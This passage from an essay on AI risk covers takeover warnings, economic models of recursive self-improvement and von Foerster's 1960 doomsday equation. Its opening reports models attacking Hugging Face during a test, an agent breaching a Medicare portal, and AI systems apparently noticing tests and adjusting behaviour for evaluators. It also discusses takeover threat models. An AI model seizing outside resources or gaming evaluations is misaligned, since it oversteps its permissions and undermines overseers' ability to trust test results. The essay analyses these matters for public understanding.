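The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, is closer to step 2. OpenAI said, according to ABC News, that the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data they needed to complete the test. Even a limited task had given them a reason to go after resources that belonged to someone else. But they were still working on the task people had set, and it is impossible to tell from a single incident how often this happens, because nobody reports the tests in which an agent stays within its limits.

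In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) drew a different lesson from another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurer. Korman thinks the real danger is poor security, a mundane problem that the laboratories make worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Korman may well be right about the poor security, but that is little comfort if the systems become more capable, since defences that fail against today's agents are unlikely to hold against better ones.

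Developers also report better behaviour from newer models in some of their own tests, but they choose those tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trustworthy model passes a safety test 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one passes it 80% of the time. Someone who initially gives a model a 50% chance of being untrustworthy should lower that to 46% if it passes and raise it to 80% if it fails.

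A pass must still count as some evidence of safety, because the tests would be pointless if people took failures as proof that AI is dangerous and passes as proof that it is hiding the danger. Claude's 84 honest reports are evidence that present methods can produce a model that follows a rule under this kind of pressure.

Extending any of this to superintelligence is guesswork. A more intelligent system should be better at working out what people want, which would remove the kind of misjudgement that Vaid probably found. But it would also be better at pursuing a wrong goal if it had one. Present failures stay small partly because the systems are too weak to do much harm, and experiments on such systems cannot show what would happen if they were more capable.

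### Losing influence without a revolt

When Joy described Kurzweil's future to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual change could itself end in an existential catastrophe, as ordinary, incremental AI development erodes people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that this could happen without a hostile machine or one decisive breakthrough.

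Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. As AI takes over the work, companies and governments need people less. Competition speeds this up. Growiec and Prettner note that a firm might prefer to leave important decisions to its managers, but will have to hand them to AI if rivals let AI make them faster and more cheaply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an outcome in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. Joy had found much the same idea in a book by Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

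Moravec also gave the natural reply, which is that governments can tax the robot industries. He thought this might support everyone in style for a long time. But governments would also need their citizens less. Norway was a healthy democracy before it found oil and has remained one while living partly on oil revenue. Its example suggests that rights and institutions can survive such a change if they are strong beforehand. This is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it offers no guarantee for countries that start with weaker ones.

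*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, because angry voters might restrict AI and people without wages would buy less of what it produces. But voters would have to agree on what was wrong, and each loss of power might bring cheaper goods and better services. This kind of disaster would at least leave signs as it developed, such as a fall in workers' share of national income.

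### Misuse and concentrated power

Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He thought that dangerous uses of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves. He doubted that anyone could build defences against them in time, and feared that the defences would be just as dangerous. The only realistic remedy he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain kinds of research.

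Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972. The precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about two decades. Joy admitted that checking on commercial technologies would be even harder and would require inspections on an unprecedented scale.

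Even a complete solution to the loss-of-control problem would not prevent misuse, because an AI that obeys its users perfectly would also obey those who want to do harm. Such an AI might even make a dictatorship more stable, because it would carry out orders that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Growiec and Prettner argue that AI also favours centralisation, because software can run on all available hardware at almost no cost per copy, so one system may eventually dominate the rest.

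The remedies also conflict. Keeping the most capable AI inside a few guarded laboratories makes it harder for terrorists to get hold of, but gives enormous power to whoever controls the laboratories. Distributing it widely has the opposite effects.

### The warnings of November 2026

Hinton hosted public lectures by Christiano in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, as announced in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). Field reports that Hinton admitted he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Hinton now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison is limited because the less intelligent systems in nature did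 not design and train the more intelligent ones, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that people will keep control.

Christiano opened with the warning he considered most important, that the next three years carry "a high risk of an AI takeover". Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in that period at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

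In the interview with Patel a week later, he put the risk at about 10% for the next year, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A 10% annual risk compounds to 27% over three years, whereas a 50% risk over that period would require about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because his 10% figure assumes some slowing and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

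Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind about the timing because of recent progress, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Such results are good evidence that AI is quickly becoming more capable, but they are not evidence that it would want to take control. Mowshowitz (2026), who shares the concern, remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The new evidence has brought the expected date forward, but the claim that superintelligence would lead to takeover still depends on the older argument.

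Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Accelerationists often say that slowing down would let China win. Christiano replies that a laboratory with weak security may be doing China's research for it, and that thieves could then race ahead just when the laboratory needs to slow down for safety. He concedes that few people share his view. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

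### The optimists' answers

Altman's answer in July, days after the Hugging Face incident, was more of a promise than an argument. He called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and said he would make sure they did not come true.

Pinker answered the pessimists at greater length that autumn, in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander had helped to write. He remarked that its most likely year was only six weeks away, although in the passage he quoted, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

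In his more substantial argument, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at forecasting and poetry. He accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but sees no reason for it to stop just below the human level.

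Alexander has the stronger argument on whether machines can surpass people. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it resembles Amodei's bottlenecks. It is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked within days, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because machines could do experiments too and would only need to be better than their human opponents to take over.

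Pinker also dismisses estimates of the risk as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so Christiano's coin-flip estimate is a judgement, however well informed. But any estimate close to zero is also a judgement, so someone who thinks the odds are unknowable has no grounds for treating them as negligible.

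Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, or to persuade governments to shut out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. This rules out the idea that the companies invented the fear, though they may still find it useful.

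According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to go much further and halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

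## Theory of whether self-improvement explodes, fades or stalls

Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. Whether he was right depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and a single equation covers the main possibilities. Let *A* be the quality of AI technology, and suppose that AI does all the research on improving it. Then

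d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*p*.

The left side is the amount of progress per year. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up the research. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* · *A*^(*p* − 1). As the technology improves, this rate rises if *p* is above 1, stays constant if *p* is 1, and falls if *p* is below 1.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, so that *c* is 0.1. With *p* = 1.5, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/20)², which reaches infinity after 20 years. With *p* = 1, it is the exponential *e*^(*t*/10). With *p* = 0.5, it is (1 + *t*/20)², and the growth rate falls to 5% a year after 20 years.

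| Years | *p* = 0.5: size (growth rate) | *p* = 1: size (growth rate) | *p* = 1.5: size (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 10 | 2.3 (6.7%) | 2.7 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| 15 | 3.1 (5.7%) | 4.5 (10%) | 16 (40%) |
| 19 | 3.8 (5.1%) | 6.7 (10%) | 400 (200%) |
| 20 | 4 (5%) | 7.4 (10%) | no value |

Progress never stops even in the fading case, where *A* passes 100 after 180 years. A complete stall requires a ceiling, which this equation leaves out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three cases and points out that the feedback may weaken over time if people, computing power or data run short.

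### How ideas become harder to find

Most recent work on the question starts from a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *E*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *E* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

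With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, so growth fades. The number of AI researchers can grow, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. *E* then grows in proportion to *A*, and *p* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, so that the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

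*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a figure from Bloom and colleagues that puts *r* at only about 0.32 for productivity in the US economy as a whole. With returns that low, self-improvement would fade quickly. The case for an explosion therefore depends on research in AI software having much higher returns than research in most fields.

### Estimates for AI software

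In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that *r* is somewhere between 1 and 4.

Tadepalli (2026) gives an example of such an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The useful output from a given amount of computing on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. But he considers estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year plausible, which would put *r* anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3.

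He compares this result with earlier ones, including those of Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
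| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that some apparent progress in software may have come from bigger computers, in which case *r* would be lower once the supply of computers stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including them would raise *r*. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

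Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast an explosion could be. They average three of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 and therefore *p* = 1.39. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With this value of *p*, each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast. Efficiency would become infinite less than two months later, so the equation has to fail around the time its results become most dramatic.

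The value of *λ*, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas researchers in Jones's formula normally hinder one another. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. But the data determine *r*, the ratio of *λ* to *β*, better than they determine either number alone. If *λ* were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still come, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

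These calculations assume full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. In their model, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% increase in model capability makes research 1.2% faster. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to *p*. If existing ideas contribute another 0.3 by helping people find new ones, *p* is 0.9 and growth fades.

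They estimate that each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Since companies introduced coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it seems to be rising. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and in its *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) they call the estimate very loose and a first draft.

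### More researchers or better ones

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) objects that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency or in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He still regards them as a useful lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

AI could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

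Twenty million mediocre researchers might fail to do what one outstanding researcher can. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same computers must cover more tasks without doing more work in total. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

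Capability is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the distribution of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

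The calculation depends on a task's length being a good measure of its difficulty, which is doubtful. Deciding which experiment to run may take an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than two weeks of routine programming.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the companies could supply much of that data.

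### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model has to finish training before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. If it never falls below a month, there can be at most 240 rounds in 20 years. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* can become huge but not infinite, whatever the value of *p*. *A* can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's early essay, where each doubling took half as long as the last.

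Ord thinks this very unlikely. A main training run can take three months or more, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. A program can rewrite the software tools around an AI model in seconds, but such changes would probably soon stop helping unless the model itself improved. Chan and colleagues say developers might get round long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient.

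Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. The difference between this and a true mathematical singularity might hardly matter to people living through it. If software doubled every week, institutions would be overwhelmed long before anyone could tell which curve progress was following. The shortest possible generation time would determine how bad this became, so Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

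### Bottlenecks in research

The part of a task that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose that 10% of a research project's time goes on steps that AI cannot speed up. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of its original time, so it is 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes everything else a hundred times as fast, the project is 9.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times as fast.

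A tenfold limit would prevent an endless explosion, but a decade of research could still be done in a year. If AI takes over more of the work, so that the share that cannot go faster falls from 10% to 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

How much a bottleneck limits progress also depends on how far a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli's formula gives the same tenfold limit if only people can do the last 10% of tasks and no substitution is possible. With the elasticity of substitution he considers most likely, 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. So a bottleneck that looks severe when tasks must be done in fixed proportions may be weak if researchers can partly work around it.

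The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, unlimited AI labour with a fixed supply of computers makes software progress at most about 32 times as fast. The example assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 0.83. Reducing it to 0.67 lowers the limit to 4, so a modest disagreement about the elasticity can determine whether self-improvement is expected to explode or stall.

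Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from data how easily labour and computing power substitute for each other. They found that the two substitute easily in one of their models but hardly at all in the other. According to Chan and colleagues, an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some ideas do need large tests. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but relatively small ones when it is low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such ideas may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, and AI might improve those predictions.

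Training data could also run short, except in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and models can learn from their own attempts. AI research has more of this quick feedback than biology does. Self-improvement might therefore succeed within AI research without producing equally rapid progress elsewhere.

### Weak links in the economy

In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy, which involves many more kinds of work than a laboratory. In their model, people and machines perform a range of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. (Nordhaus's model of the singularity depends on a related elasticity, between capital and labour.) When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and accounts for less of total spending. The tasks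 people still do then limit growth. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay roughly constant for ever. If they take over every task, including the production of ideas, growth can become infinite in finite time.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, compared this kind of model with American history. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of later productivity growth in the private business sector would have disappeared. They attribute this to "weak links", the least productive tasks, which limit total output however good machines become at other tasks.

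In the model's projections, US growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, so the disagreement with people who expect an explosion is at least as much about when it will happen as about whether it will.

The figures are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and they call one measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) uses an earlier version of their paper, in which they forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026)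 find US data consistent with weak links and with firms investing too little in the reorganisation that AI requires, but those data describe the effects of AI so far, when it was far less capable.

Jones's best historical evidence is the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers could do only some of the work, and people had to do the rest. This is a strong argument against expecting growth to keep pace with computing power, but a weaker one if AI could also do the work that computers left to people.

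Weak links limit rapid growth more than they limit disasters. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that an attacker has to break only one link of a chain. An AI that is superhuman at programming and at nothing else would do little for growth, but it could help someone hack into a virology laboratory or the financial system.

### Even odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and thought the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century were "about even". In 2021, Davidson had tentatively put the chance of such growth at 30%, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrived.

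Their first argument is that AI would let an economy increase all its inputs by investing. At present a country can build more factories but cannot manufacture workers. If it could, higher output would pay for more machines and AI workers, who would produce more goods and more ideas. In their model, growth becomes hyperbolic if *r* and the exponent on capital, including AI workers, add up to more than 1. With Bloom and colleagues' *r* of 0.32, any exponent above 0.68 is enough, a modest requirement. So even if returns to research are too low for an explosion in software alone, they could still support one in the whole economy.

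The second argument does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker requires as much computing as a human brain, which they took to be 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at the time. If the economy invested about 20% of its income in AI workers and other capital, output could grow by more than 30% a year.

This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. With Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, an AI worker would cost about $300,000, and growth would not become explosive even if all income were saved. With Moravec's 10^14, saving about 4% of income would be enough. Cheaper hardware or more efficient software makes explosive growth easier to reach, but land, energy and factories could impose limits that this simple model leaves out.

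Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply, perhaps only for a time. They took the objection that regulation could prevent this seriously, but thought the regulation would have to be global and lasting, since AI is profitable and training it keeps getting cheaper. They complained that most objections about bottlenecks lack numbers. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied some numbers, though their model is of a US economy in which people still do much of the work for decades.

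Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they now have a financial interest in the subject. In an interview that April they said that AI able to replace remote workers was probably decades away. They doubted that software alone would produce the intelligence explosion Good described, but they still expected explosive growth, with the economy doubling every year or two once AI could do most jobs.

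### Chalmers, Allen and Thorstad

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether intelligence can keep increasing, and their dispute is closely related to the one about *p*. David Chalmers gave Good's argument a careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any person.
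3. If so, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers argued for the second premise on the grounds that the method that produces human-level AI can probably be extended. Better programming can produce a better program, for example, whereas having children does not reliably produce more intelligent people. For the third premise, he had to assume that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

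If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th is more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point, assuming such a scale makes sense. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers's argument is valid, but it cannot show which series is closer to the truth.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" would slow progress, because the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. Faster computers would not help without software as capable as the mind, and Allen and Greaves thought writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

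Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and roughly half of those describe the brain. Trillions of connections must therefore come from a much shorter set of instructions that repeats the same patterns many times. This is a good answer to the claim that scientists must understand each connection separately. But short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the brain's development also depends on the body and years of experience.

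Developers have since avoided much of this dispute by training large networks on data without understanding the brain in detail, and often without understanding the networks. That undermines Allen and Greaves's claim about what AI requires, but not the general form of the brake, which is that each further advance takes more research than the last, as *β* also measures.

David Thorstad made the fullest philosophical case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim of long, accelerating growth in intelligence needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have offered little. His reasons for doubt were that ideas become harder to find, some part of the process may become a bottleneck, and physical limits eventually apply. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance,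 as in chess.

His opponents can use the returns estimates to answer his point about ideas, because harder ideas do not prevent an explosion if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate. They can use Ord's paper to answer his point about chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the rating scale, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by 78% a year. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence.

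That answer also weakens confident claims on the other side, because a number on a chart can grow without intelligence growing. Thorstad is right that the evidence does not justify expecting many rounds of acceleration. But the pessimists' case does not require many rounds, since a process that stalled after a few years could still leave machines much more intelligent than people.

### AI as a normal technology

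Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its effects will take decades, because researchers must first invent better methods, then companies must turn them into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. Faster research does little to speed up this last stage.

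Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they rearranged their factories around small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. People have good reason to test AI products slowly in such settings. For example, a program that many US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

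They also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They doubt that high benchmark scores measure usefulness, since passing a bar examination is only a small part of being a lawyer. They argue that a system more intelligent than people would not automatically have power over them, because organisations decide what it may do and can monitor it, restrict it or leave people in charge of important decisions.

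Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, reached a similar conclusion with arithmetic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

- AI can affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, weighted by their value.
- Using it will be profitable within ten years for about 23% of these, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI reduces labour costs in those tasks by about 27%, which is about 14% of their total costs.
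- Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the result depends on inputs based on the AI of 2023. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and obtained 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. If AI affected half of all tasks, was profitable to use in 80% of those, and reduced total costs by 30%, productivity would rise by 12% in a decade. Even this would be far from explosive growth, because the formula counts only savings on existing work. It leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of discovery, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

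### Which premises 2026 has weakened

Acemoglu's inputs are the most outdated. He thought AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years, but within two years AI systems had settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. He based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments in which chatbots helped people write or answer customers. Agents that carry out a day's programming are a different product, though only economic statistics can show how much firms save by using them.

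Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages describe AI laboratories poorly, though they still describe hospitals and factories well. A company that invents an AI method is also its first user, and it can put a new model to work on research almost at once. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Slow diffusion through the rest of the economy would slow this loop only if a shortage of customers left the laboratories unable to pay for computers.

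The belief that AI could not do research at all is also no longer tenable. This supports the first part of Good's argument but has much less bearing on *r*, because a laboratory can automate most of its work and still find that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Some tasks also remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The year's results have not settled how much computing power experiments need, and that need may be the strongest remaining technical reason to expect self-improvement to fade.

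## Long-run population and output data

Some economists think that human population and output grew for thousands of years through a feedback loop like the one Erdil and Besiroglu expect from AI workers. If they are right, hyperbolic growth is the historical norm, and the steady growth of rich countries since the nineteenth century is an exception that AI might end.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known hyperbola in this debate comes from a paper about overpopulation. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that the best-fitting curve was

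population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

For 1960, the term in brackets is 66.87, which is 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. But von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population may cope better with nature, because people communicate and cooperate. In their formula, every extra billion people raises the annual growth rate by about 0.56 percentage points.

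| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population fell below the prediction in about 1993. The formula's overestimate then grew very quickly, because each doubling it predicts takes about half the time left before doomsday. For the day before doomsday, it gives some 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. According to Selecciones (2026), UN data put the real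 number at just over 8.3 billion in February.

The population growth rate began to fall long before the total dropped below the formula's prediction. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, whereas the formula implies about 4.6% for a population of 8.3 billion. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the formula diverged from the data because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

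Von Foerster and his co-authors did not mean the date literally. The day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, and their margin of error was five and a half years either way. They were more serious about the trend. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and they warned that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They wanted societies to find a way to hold the population constant, which they said would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster was partly joking but wanted people to act before finite resources forced them to. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, so the curve stopped fitting in roughly the way he and his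 co-authors had hoped.

### One good fit, many possible dates

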